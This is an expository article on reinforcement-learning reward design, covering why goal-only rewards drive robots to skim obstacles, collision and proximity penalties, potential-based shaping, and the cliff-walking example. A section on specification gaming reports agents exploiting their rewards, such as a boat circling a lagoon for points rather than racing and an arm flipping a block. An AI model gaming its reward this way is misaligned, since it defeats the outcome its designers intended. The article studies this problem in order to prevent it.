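# Why rewarding only goal arrival leads learning agents to pass too close to obstacles, and how side effects might be prevented

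## Rewards, shaping and side effects

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. If the only reward comes from reaching a destination, the agent tends to learn routes that pass very close to obstacles, and small steering errors then turn some of those close passes into collisions. Designers do not intend this result and often do not foresee it. It is a small, measurable example of a wider problem, which is that a formal objective covers only what someone thought to include.

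### A robot, a room and a pillar

A wheeled robot might have to cross a room that is empty except for a round pillar with a radius of one metre. The robot is a disc with a radius of 25 centimetres. It starts five metres from the pillar's centre and has to reach a point five metres beyond the centre.

The state is the description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and heading. An action is what the robot does next, say a move of ten centimetres in some direction. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number and may be zero or negative. One attempt at the crossing, from the start until the robot arrives or runs out of time, is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor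 γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and a reward loses value the longer it takes to arrive. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, meaning a higher average over whatever is left to chance. The word "optimal" implies nothing more than that. A policy is optimal for a particular reward, and if the reward is a bad one the optimal policy may be bad too.

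The simplest reward for this robot is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Designers often add a step penalty, a small fixed loss at every time step, to discourage delay. A reward like this, with nothing added except perhaps a step penalty or a discount, is called a goal-only reward. Suppose the robot can take two routes. One bends round the pillar so tightly that the robot's side brushes the surface; it is about 10.3 metres long and takes 104 steps. The other stays half a metre clear of the pillar; it is about 10.6 metres long and takes 107 steps. With a step penalty of 0.001, the tight route returns 0.896 and the wide one 0.893. With a discount of 0.99 instead, they return roughly 0.355 and 0.345. Both rewards slightly favour the tight route because they depend only on how many steps the robot takes to reach the goal, not on how close it passes to the pillar.

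The half metre in this example is the robot's clearance, the distance between its body and the nearest obstacle surface. A near miss is a pass with very small clearance and no contact. A goal-only reward does not penalise near misses.

An obvious fix is to add a collision penalty, which the robot receives only when it touches something. In some experiments a collision ends the episode, while in others the episode continues and the penalty repeats. For example, the simulated arm-reaching task in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every step that the tip of the arm spends inside a pillar.

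*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) describes a robot that receives 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for hitting an obstacle, and says that in theory "this is all that is necessary for the robot to learn the optimal policy". The claim is correct if "optimal" has the technical sense above, but the experiment did not test whether a bystander would call that policy careful. Smart and Kaelbling ran the task on a real robot with one obstacle, at constant forward speed, and ended each run at the goal or at the first collision. They measured the number of steps to the goal and the number of successful runs out of ten. Neither measure distinguishes a pass at one centimetre from a pass at one metre. They also used a discount factor of 0.9 in this task, so three extra steps reduce the discounted value of the goal reward by 27 percent. This strongly favoured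 short routes, even though the reward contained no step cost.

Smart and Kaelbling worried that the robot might not learn anything at all. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is sparse, and an untrained robot that moves more or less at random may go a very long time without receiving it. They simulated such a robot in a corridor ten metres long. Even with the most favourable limit on turning speed, it took slightly over two hours to reach the far end for the first time, about as long as all the training on the real robot. To get round this, they drove the robot with a joystick or a simple hand-written controller while the learning program observed. Many other designers have changed the reward instead.

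### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

The general name for adding extra terms to a reward is reward shaping, and the literature uses it for two quite different things.

In one sense, shaping is a hint. The designer of the pillar robot might give it a small reward for each step toward the goal and subtract that reward when it moves away. The task stays the same, but the robot gets information along the way instead of having to find the goal by luck. The hint succeeds if the robot learns sooner and ends up with a policy that was already optimal without it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping, called potential-based shaping, that is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

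In the other sense, shaping means adding a new penalty. A proximity penalty, for example, subtracts reward at every step the robot spends within half a metre of the pillar, and subtracts more the closer the robot comes. Once the penalties along the tight route add up to more than the 0.003 that the robot gains by taking it, the wide route has the higher return and the optimal policy changes, as the designer intended.

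Authors do not always distinguish reward shaping from other changes to the reward. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026), in which a robot arm reaches for a target among ten spherical obstacles, uses "reward shaping" for a term based on an artificial potential field, a function over space that path planners have long used to steer robots away from obstacles. According to a footnote in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), the phrase sometimes refers to arbitrary changes to the reward. The word "potential" adds to the confusion. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers a reward equal to the (discounted) change in a potential between one state and the next. It does not cover a penalty based on the value of a potential at every step.

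A reward meant only as a hint can also change the agent's objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, notes that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which trajectories earn the most reward, and that a bonus at every step can favour long episodes over finished ones. This could happen with Smart and Kaelbling's example of a non-sparse reward for obstacle avoidance, which is the sum of the distances to the obstacles divided by the distance to the goal. It rewards clearance, but it is positive at every step and grows without bound as the robot nears the goal, so a robot that hovered just short of the goal could collect more than one that arrived.

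*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) separates the true reward, which measures the outcomes people want, from shaping rewards, which encourage behaviour that usually leads to those outcomes. Under this distinction, a penalty for small clearance would generally count as shaping. The paper reviews 19 publications on learned driving and judges 13 to contain shaping. One of its examples is a reward for increasing the distance from other vehicles. It treats distance as a heuristic for good driving and the absence of crashes as the outcome that matters. A designer who rewards distance may get more of it at the expense of avoiding crashes.

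If nobody minds how close a robot comes to a concrete pillar as long as it never touches it, clearance is only a means, and Knox and colleagues classify it correctly. Their classification is doubtful if the obstacle is a person, because a pass at two centimetres is unpleasant even without contact, so a penalty for it measures an outcome. They grant that the boundary is unclear when nobody has written down the true objective, which is the normal situation in robotics. One can still ask designers to state whether they penalise closeness as an outcome or as a means of preventing collisions. Of the papers Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping, and none of them described how its shaping terms differed from its true reward. In its open problems for multi-agent learning and learning from recorded data, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*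 (2026) likewise calls for theory that distinguishes shaping that speeds up learning from shaping that changes the objective.

### Specification gaming

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a reward that went wrong, in which researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one just as it reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average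 20 percent higher than human players.

This type of behaviour is called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and most later work has used their definition. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one and received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

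Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat race as a case of bad shaping because the points changed the optimal policy from finishing to circling. That description fits only if finishing was the true reward and the points were hints added to it. In OpenAI's account, the points were the whole reward. They may have been meant as a hint, but there was no separate reward for finishing that they could have distorted. The disagreement is minor, but it shows how much the classification depends on a "true" objective that existed only in the designers' heads.

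Knox and colleagues object to the term "specification gaming" and its older near-synonym "reward hacking" because they "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent", which has correctly optimised the reward it received. The point is fair, and it applies equally to a robot that grazes a pillar. The robot isn't being reckless, because it is following a policy that scores well on the rewards it was trained on.

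### Negative side effects

The pillar example fits more naturally under side effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. They wrote that an objective that concentrates on one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to all the others, and that an agent maximising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. In the pillar example, the advantage was three steps in 107.

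A negative side effect is an unwanted change to the world that the objective does not mention and the task does not require. Victoria Krakovna, lead author of work on specification gaming, explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP that if an agent breaks a vase by taking the direct path across a room, this is a side effect because the agent could have gone around the vase. A robot that clears away a mess also changes the room, but that change is not a side effect because the task requires it.

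Designers can add a penalty for breaking a vase, but Amodei and colleagues argued that an agent may be able to damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that nobody can be expected to list them all.

Strictly speaking, a near miss is not a side effect, because it leaves the pillar unchanged, but it puts the robot where a slight error would cause one. In a similar case, Amodei and colleagues said that one might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never spilled a drop. Small clearance is likewise usually objectionable because a collision could easily have happened.

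### How the two overlap

Both failures are errors in the objective. Amodei and colleagues therefore class them together as cases in which maximising the stated objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each problem its own small test environment. In both, a performance function hidden from the agent scores how well it does what the designers wanted.

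The boat never raced because it was rewarded for something other than the intended outcome, and the more reward it collected, the less it raced. The robot that skims the pillar does arrive, as its designers asked, but its reward leaves out something else that matters. Knox and colleagues list separate repairs for these two problems. The designer fixes a loophole by removing the reward that encourages it, and fixes a missing attribute by adding it to the reward.

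Distinguishing side effects from specification gaming helps show where to look for the repair. The distinction disappears if the intended outcome is read so broadly that every side effect counts as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues' definition permits such a reading, since it sets no limit on how much the intention can include. One could then say that the skimming robot is gaming its specification, because the intended outcome was always "cross the room at a sensible distance from things". Even with the distinction in place, a single case can involve both, as with the boat that never finished the race and also rammed other boats.

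Proposals for dealing with the omission fall into four groups. Some designers would add the missing cost to the reward, for instance as a proximity penalty. Others would leave the reward unchanged and set a separate limit, so that the agent maximises its return only among policies that keep expected collisions below some level. Still others argue that no list of specific costs will ever be long enough, and that agents should be penalised for any change to the world beyond what the task needs. A fourth proposal is for agents to learn from people which side effects they mind, since people already know what matters. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether a penalty in the reward can replace a limit, whether collisions come from the reward or from other causes such as poor sensing and unfinished learning, and whether more capable agents will cause fewer side effects without any special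 remedy. All four proposals assume some explanation of why the best path under a goal-only reward runs right up against the pillar.

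## Why the best path touches the obstacle

The tight route round the pillar is only three steps shorter than the wide one, but if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, with a penalty for each step or a discount, the optimal path leaves no clearance. This is because the shortest path round an obstacle touches it, however the agent learns.

### The length of a detour

Let the start and the goal lie on opposite sides of a round pillar, each at a distance L from its centre. Let R be the pillar's radius, and treat the robot for the moment as a single point. A robot that keeps a clearance of at least c has to stay outside a circle of radius r = R + c. The shortest way round that circle is the line a string would take if someone pulled it tight between start and goal. It consists of a straight segment that just touches the circle, an arc along the circle, and a second straight segment.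 By Pythagoras, each straight segment has length √(L² − r²). The arc spans an angle of 2 arcsin(r/L), in radians, so its length is r times that. The whole path therefore has length

P(c) = 2√(L² − r²) + 2r arcsin(r/L).

The derivative of P with respect to c is the extra length per unit of extra clearance. The straight segments contribute −2r/√(L² − r²) to it, and the arc contributes 2 arcsin(r/L) + 2r/√(L² − r²). The square-root terms cancel, which leaves

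dP/dc = 2 arcsin(r/L).

This is positive for every r above zero, so any increase in clearance makes the path longer. With L = 5 metres and R = 1 metre, the path is 10.20 metres long along the surface and 10.45 metres long with half a metre of clearance. The first centimetre of clearance adds about 4 millimetres to the path.

The formula also works for a disc-shaped robot if we add the robot's radius to the pillar's and still treat the robot as a point. For the robot with a radius of 25 centimetres, R becomes 1.25 metres, and the formula gives lengths of 10.31 metres for the tight route and 10.62 metres for the wide one.

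A step cost and a discount both favour shorter paths, so either one favours a clearance of zero. This holds for a step cost of any size, because nothing in a goal-only reward favours a wider clearance. However, such a reward depends on the number of whole steps, so paths of slightly different lengths can tie. If the robot moves exactly ten centimetres at a time, every clearance up to about 15 centimetres takes the same 104 steps. With shorter steps, the tie covers a narrower range of clearances.

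The best clearance is the smallest one physically possible, where the slope of travel distance against clearance is still positive. Moving the path one centimetre outward from there adds 4 millimetres of travel, and moving it one centimetre inward causes a collision. By contrast, the slope at the minimum of an ordinary smooth curve is zero, so a small deviation in either direction makes almost no difference.

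The saving also shrinks as the start and goal move further from the pillar. If each were 50 metres from the pillar's centre, half a metre of clearance would add only about 2.5 centimetres to a journey of 100 metres. The best path would still touch the pillar, but the difference might be too small to affect what the robot learns. The derivation describes the optimal policy, and an imperfectly trained robot may stay further out by accident.

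If there is neither a step cost nor a discount, every path that arrives without a collision has the same return. The robot then gains and loses nothing by passing right beside the pillar, or by circling the room three times first. The path it learns depends on how its training happened to go. Designers rarely want that, and a discount may be present even if nobody thought about it. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, for example, the discount factor of 0.99 was the learning software's default.

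### Shortest paths among corners

The result holds for a pillar of any shape. If a path bends in open space, cutting the bend with a short straight line makes the path shorter. A shortest path can therefore bend only where an obstacle prevents the cut, which means at the obstacle's surface. If the straight line to the goal is blocked, the shortest path has to bend somewhere, so it has to touch an obstacle.

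Roboticists knew this long before they trained robots by reward. Lozano-Pérez and Wesley (1979), in *An Algorithm for Planning Collision-Free Paths Among Polyhedral Obstacles*, considered a point moving on a plane among obstacles with straight sides. The shortest collision-free path is a straight line if nothing is in the way, and otherwise a series of straight lines that turn only at corners of the obstacles. A planner therefore needs to search only a finite network, called a visibility graph, whose nodes are the start, the goal and all the corners. A link joins two nodes if the straight line between them crosses no obstacle. The shortest route through this network is the shortest path in the plane. The early mobile robot Shakey navigated by this method.

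A real robot that steered its centre through a corner would hit the obstacle with its side. Lozano-Pérez and Wesley prevented this by "growing" each obstacle by the shape of the robot, to cover every position of the robot's reference point that would cause a collision. They could then treat the robot as a point again when planning its path. Adding the robot's radius to the pillar's is the simplest case of this. Growing the obstacles prevents overlap but creates no clearance, because the planned path runs through the corners of the enlarged obstacles, where the robot's body just touches the real ones.

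In three dimensions, the shortest path generally bends at points along the edges of solids, not only at their corners. Lozano-Pérez and Wesley approximated this path by adding nodes along the edges, which required more computation.

They also saw that the shortest path is not always what one wants. A moving object usually has to come close to obstacles in only a few places, such as its start and goal. Elsewhere, they wrote, "it is often undesirable to move close to the obstacles". They used this observation mainly to save computing time. Where the object did not need to come close, their planner could replace a complicated obstacle with one simple shape that enclosed it. Because the enclosing shape is larger than the obstacle, the path also tends to pass further from the real surface.

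Their planner used an exact map and a correct algorithm, without learning or rewards, and its shortest paths still ran along the obstacles. So the same behaviour in a trained robot is not by itself a sign that the training went wrong.

### What a collision penalty changes

A collision penalty creates no clearance for a robot that follows its path perfectly, because the penalty is zero whether the robot is one centimetre or one metre from the obstacle. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* describes a collision-only reward as flat with respect to clearance everywhere outside the obstacle, and concludes that under a step cost the best policy should touch the obstacle's surface, or pass through the obstacle where that gives a higher total reward than the detour. In the example with L = 5 and R = 1, driving straight through the pillar would shorten the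 path by 20 centimetres. Once the penalty exceeds the step cost of those 20 centimetres, the best path stays outside the pillar, and increasing the penalty further does not move it.

Errors in movement change this, because a robot that plans to pass two centimetres from the pillar may hit it. The size of this effect can be calculated for a simple case. The numbers that follow come from that illustrative calculation, not from an experiment.

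Suppose that travel costs 1 per metre and that contact costs a single penalty K. At the closest point the robot is off its planned path by a random distance, towards the pillar or away from it. The error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A collision occurs if the error towards the pillar exceeds the planned clearance. The expected cost of a crossing is then

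P(c) + K × (probability that the error exceeds c).

The best clearance is the one at which a little more of it costs as much in travel as it saves in expected collisions:

2 arcsin((R + c)/L) = (K/σ) φ(c/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For σ = 5 centimetres and K = 10, the solution is a clearance of about 16 centimetres. At that point another centimetre lengthens the path by 4.7 millimetres, which costs 0.0047, and reduces the expected collision cost by the same amount.

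| Penalty K | Error in training (σ) | Best clearance | Collisions if the error is 5 cm | Collisions if the error is 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 cm | 16 cm | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 5 cm | 19 cm | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 cm | 22 cm | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 14 |
| 10 | 15 cm | 42 cm | practically none | 1 in 360 |

Making the penalty ten times larger adds only about three centimetres of clearance, because the bell curve falls so steeply in its tail that a small extra distance offsets a much larger penalty. In this model, the clearance grows roughly in proportion to the error but only with the square root of the logarithm of the penalty. Tripling the error in training therefore increases the clearance far more than multiplying the penalty by a hundred.

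The clearance suits the errors that occurred in training and can be far too small for larger ones. A robot trained with errors of 5 centimetres and a penalty of 10 hits the pillar about once in 1,500 crossings under the same conditions. If its real errors are 15 centimetres, perhaps because the floor is slippery or the sensors are worse than in simulation, it hits the pillar about one time in seven. Training with a penalty 100 times larger would only have reduced this to one in fourteen.

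The formula assumes that the robot knows its collision probability exactly, but a learning robot has to estimate it from crossings that ended in collisions. If collisions happen once in 17,000 crossings, a training run of a few thousand crossings will probably contain none. Without collisions, the robot receives no penalty for passing a little closer, so its path can drift toward the obstacle until collisions become common enough to affect what it learns.

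The model is also crude in having only one error at one point, whereas a real robot would correct its course on the way. Real errors may also include rare, large ones that are almost impossible under the bell curve. If these are common enough in training, the best clearance will be larger than in the table, and if they first appear after training, the collision rate will be higher. In either case, with a collision penalty alone, the robot has a reason to keep its distance only to the extent that training includes errors that end in contact.

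### Cliff walking

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives an example of this dependence that is small enough to count by hand. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. The code for the example in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Future rewards are not discounted.

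The shortest safe path goes up one square, right eleven squares along the edge of the cliff, and down one square to the goal. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. A more cautious path goes up to the top row before crossing and takes 17 moves, for a return of −17. The path along the edge is therefore optimal for an agent that never makes a mistake.

While it learns, however, the agent deliberately makes some moves at random, because if it always took the action it currently rated best, it might never discover a better one. Sutton and Barto had it pick a random direction on one move in ten, a common method called ε-greedy exploration, here with ε = 0.1. Since there are four directions, about one move in forty is a random move down, which beside the cliff means a fall.

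They compared two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action in that state and then carrying on. After each move, both adjust the entry slightly towards the reward r just received plus an estimate of what will follow from the next state s′. They differ only in that estimate:

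Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the largest value over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The name Sarsa comes from the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that the rule uses.

Consider an agent on a square beside the cliff that is about to move right, to another square beside the cliff. Q-learning values the next square by the best action available there, which is to keep going right. The −100 enters the table only in the entry for moving down, which doesn't affect the maximum. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random. About one time in forty that action is "down", and part of the −100 then passes into the value of the previous square. Over many episodes, this lowers the values of all the squares along the edge.

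Each move along the cliff edge carries a one in forty chance of losing 100 points, which is an expected loss of 2.5 points per move, not counting the time it takes to start again. Over the ten squares beside the cliff, this comes to about 25 points, while the edge path saves only four. For an agent that will keep making random moves, the edge path is therefore much worse than the longer one.

As the two rules imply, Q-learning in Sutton and Barto's experiment learned the values of the optimal policy, which runs along the edge, and occasionally fell off because of its random moves. Sarsa learned the longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode during training. *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* reports the same pattern in a later run of the example, where Sarsa kept away from the cliff and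 took more steps. It describes Q-learning's choice as increasing both the reward and the fluctuation. The route along the edge does offer more reward when followed without random moves, but in Sutton and Barto's training runs the falls lost more reward than the shorter route gained.

Sarsa stays away from the cliff only because the agent sometimes moves at random. Sutton and Barto note that if ε, the probability of a random move, were gradually reduced, both Sarsa and Q-learning would converge to the optimal policy, which is the path along the edge. Training schedules often reduce ε in this way, so a designer cannot rely on Sarsa to keep the agent clear of the edge.

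The −100 is a collision penalty, and its size does not affect the route that Q-learning eventually settles on. With a penalty of −10,000, the optimal path would still take 13 moves and score −13, because it never enters the cliff. Under Sarsa with constant exploration, a larger penalty does make the edge less attractive, because the value estimates weight the penalty by a nonzero probability of falling.

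If the slips came from the environment instead of the agent's own exploration, both algorithms would learn to stay back from the edge, and they would continue to do so after exploration ended. Suppose wind pushed the agent down one square on one move in forty, whatever action it chose. Falls would then follow the action "right" as well as the action "down", and Q-learning would also count those falls against moving right. The robot with errors of 5 centimetres is in the same position, since its clearance is part of its optimal policy. The weakness, as in the table above, is that errors after training may differ from those during training.

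### Why potential-based shaping cannot create a margin

A designer might hope to get clearance from potential-based shaping, but its guarantee rules this out.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, restate the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task like the robot's, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another.) The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

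F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever potential the designer picks, the policies that were optimal without F are still optimal with it, and no others become optimal.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. This cancellation, called telescoping, leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, and if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

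Jenner and colleagues connect this to physics, where the name "potential" comes from. A walker who climbs a hill and returns to the same height gains no potential energy, whichever path she takes. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with extra reward for progress towards a goal, and in a well-known failure, the rider learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely. If progress is measured as a change in potential, the rider gains no extra reward overall from a closed loop (without discounting), because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

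Suppose the designer of the pillar robot chooses a potential, Φ, to encourage clearance. Φ is zero when the robot is at least half a metre from the pillar. When the robot is closer, Φ is its distance from the pillar in metres minus 0.5. A robot that passes along the surface might have potentials of 0, −0.2, −0.5, −0.2 and 0 at successive points. Without discounting, its extra rewards are −0.2, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.2, which add up to zero. The robot loses reward as it approaches the pillar and regains all of it as it leaves. A robot on the wide route receives no extra reward, so its total is also zero, and the tight route keeps its three-step advantage. With discounting, the individual rewards differ slightly, but their discounted total is still zero.

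A proximity penalty based on the same distances would subtract 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 from the robot's reward at the three points inside the half metre. The robot would lose 0.9 in total and regain none of it. The potential-field term in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* penalises a robot arm in the same way, so it can change the arm's best path.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when episodes end, the designer also has to set the potential of every final state to zero. The agent normally gives back each state's potential on the next move, but there is no next move after the last state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), following work by Grześ, identifies the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) as the one that can change the optimal policy, because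 it depends on the state in which the episode ends.

Suppose that a collision ends the pillar robot's episode. If the potential after the collision is zero, as the theorem requires, the final step into the pillar gives back everything the robot lost through shaping on the approach, so the shaping does not even discourage the collision. If the designer forgets this condition and leaves the potential at −0.5, the robot keeps the loss, and the shaping acts as an additional collision penalty. This may change the optimal policy, but the leftover term depends only on where and when the episode ended. It is therefore the same for every path that reaches the goal in the same number of steps, regardless of clearance.

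The theorem also has a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. Only the potential-based form is therefore safe without any knowledge of the task. In a given task, an extra reward of another form may still leave the best policy unchanged, for example if it is very small.

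A designer usually knows some of what the robot cannot do, such as jump through the pillar or across the room. Jenner and colleagues proved that excluding such moves generally does not make other kinds of shaping harmless. They assumed that the designer knows which moves between states are possible but not how likely they are, and that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Under those assumptions, potential-based shaping is still the only kind that preserves the optimal policies for every reward. The second assumption roughly holds for a robot that can steer.

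All these results are about optimal policies, and training may stop before it reaches one. A potential that is lower near the pillar can keep a robot away from it for a while. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes a connection between shaping and Q-learning's initial values, so one can think of the potential as a first guess about which states are good. The guess strongly influences behaviour early in training, and further experience gradually corrects it. If a robot still keeps half a metre away when training ends, this may be only because training ended early, and the robot would tend to move closer with more training. The theorem by itself also does not settle what happens in large systems built on neural networks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats as a separate question when the guarantee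 still holds with common components such as reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training.

One could also try to convert a proximity penalty into potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues developed a way to do this for any reward that depends only on the current state and action, using a potential that also depends on the action and on time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. To avoid this, they proposed reducing the extra reward as training goes on, so that it no longer affects the policy by the end. Applied to a proximity penalty, this method would keep the robot away from the pillar while it was learning and then remove its reason for staying away.

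## The view that the missing cost belongs in the reward

People who build robots usually care how close those robots pass to things. If the reward leaves this out, the most direct fix is to subtract something whenever the robot comes too close. In the pillar example, the reward included a penalty for every step but none for closeness, so the designer should add one.

A proximity penalty is also practical because it leaves the training algorithm unchanged. After training, the robot's policy already takes the wider route, so the robot needs neither the penalty nor an extra component to check its actions. The penalty also lets the robot go through a narrow doorway if the way round is long enough, which a fixed minimum clearance of half a metre would never allow.

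### How the penalty moves the best path

Designers often make the penalty quadratic. If d is the clearance, m the margin inside which the penalty applies and w its weight, the robot loses

w × ((m − d)/m)² when d is less than m, and nothing otherwise.

The loss is w at the surface, a quarter of w halfway out and zero at the edge of the margin.

The pillar example shows how the penalty changes the best path. The point robot again passes the one-metre pillar, with a travel cost of 1 per metre, but each metre travelled within half a metre of the pillar now also incurs the penalty. The clearances below come from an illustrative calculation for paths with the taut-string shape described earlier.

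If the penalty adds 10 percent to the cost of travel along the surface (w = 0.1), the best clearance is about 13 centimetres. If it doubles that cost (w = 1), the best clearance is about 44 centimetres, and with w = 10 it is about 49 centimetres. Below roughly 7 percent, the penalty is too weak to justify a detour, and the best path still touches the pillar.

The best clearance depends on how quickly travel increases and the penalty falls as the agent moves away from the obstacle. At the surface, another centimetre of clearance adds 4 millimetres of travel but reduces the penalty along the whole pass, and if the penalty has a large enough weight, that reduction is worth more than the extra travel. At the outer edge of the margin, where the penalty has levelled off to zero, another centimetre adds 6 millimetres of travel and no longer reduces the penalty. The best clearance therefore lies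 inside the margin, so a designer who sets the margin at half a metre gets somewhat less than half a metre of clearance.

With a large enough weight, the optimum is now a smooth minimum, so an error of a centimetre in either direction makes the result only slightly worse. The robot also learns from close passes that end safely, where a collision penalty would not apply.

### A robot arm and two hidden pillars

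The most direct test of this argument is in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, by Ziyi Hao. A simulated Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, had to bring its tip to a goal behind two upright pillars. The pillars were 21 centimetres high and 3 centimetres in radius, and at least one blocked the straight line from the start to each goal.

The policy received nine numbers giving the position and velocity of the tip and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. The pillars' usual positions were the same in every episode, so the arm could learn them from experience, but each pillar also drifted at random by up to 15 millimetres either way. Hao trained the arm with pillars of one size and then tested it with thicker ones, up to 5.5 centimetres in radius, a change the arm could not detect.

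The full reward included several terms besides the 5 points for reaching the goal. Each step subtracted the remaining distance to the goal and a fixed 0.05, plus another 0.2 if the arm was inside a pillar. The arm also gained a little for progress and lost a little for abrupt changes of speed. The proximity penalty was the quadratic one above, with a margin of 8 centimetres and a weight of 1.5, summed over both pillars. A further penalty discouraged the arm from going over the top of them.

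Hao compared this reward with four reduced versions and trained each version 30 times from different random seeds. Each trained policy attempted 50 goals at each pillar size. A safe success is an episode in which the tip reaches the goal without entering a pillar.

| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | 3.5 cm | 4 cm | 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
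| Without the progress term | 45.8 mm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| Without the proximity and height penalties | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 69.3% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Without the proximity penalty only | 8.4 mm | 83.6% | 64.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Distance, collisions and step cost only | 9.7 mm | 95.3% | 68.1% | 30.2% | 9.7% |

The two versions with the proximity penalty kept nearly five times as much clearance as the others. With pillars of the size used in training, Hao found no significant difference in safe success between the full reward and the version without either penalty. A designer who tested only under training conditions could have concluded that the proximity penalty was useless. When the pillars' radius increased by half a centimetre, safe success fell by 23 percentage points for the version without either penalty but did not fall for the full version.

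With the proximity penalty, the arm learned to stay farther from the pillars but not to adapt to thicker ones. Its tip kept a fixed distance from the centre of a pillar, about 78 millimetres with the penalty and 40 without, so each extra millimetre of radius removed a millimetre of clearance. The radius grew by at most 25 millimetres, well within the 48-millimetre buffer of the arm trained with the penalty. The results for thicker pillars follow almost directly from these clearances, so the informative finding is that training produced a large buffer in run after run. All 30 runs with the full reward still had a safe success rate of at least 50 percent with the thickest pillars, compared with one of the 30 runs without the two penalties.

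The penalty also made policies stop colliding earlier in training. Hao recorded the training step after which a policy had no more collisions in its periodic tests. The median was 15,000 steps with the full reward and 127,500 without the two penalties, and nine of the 30 runs without them still had collisions when training ended at 150,000 steps.

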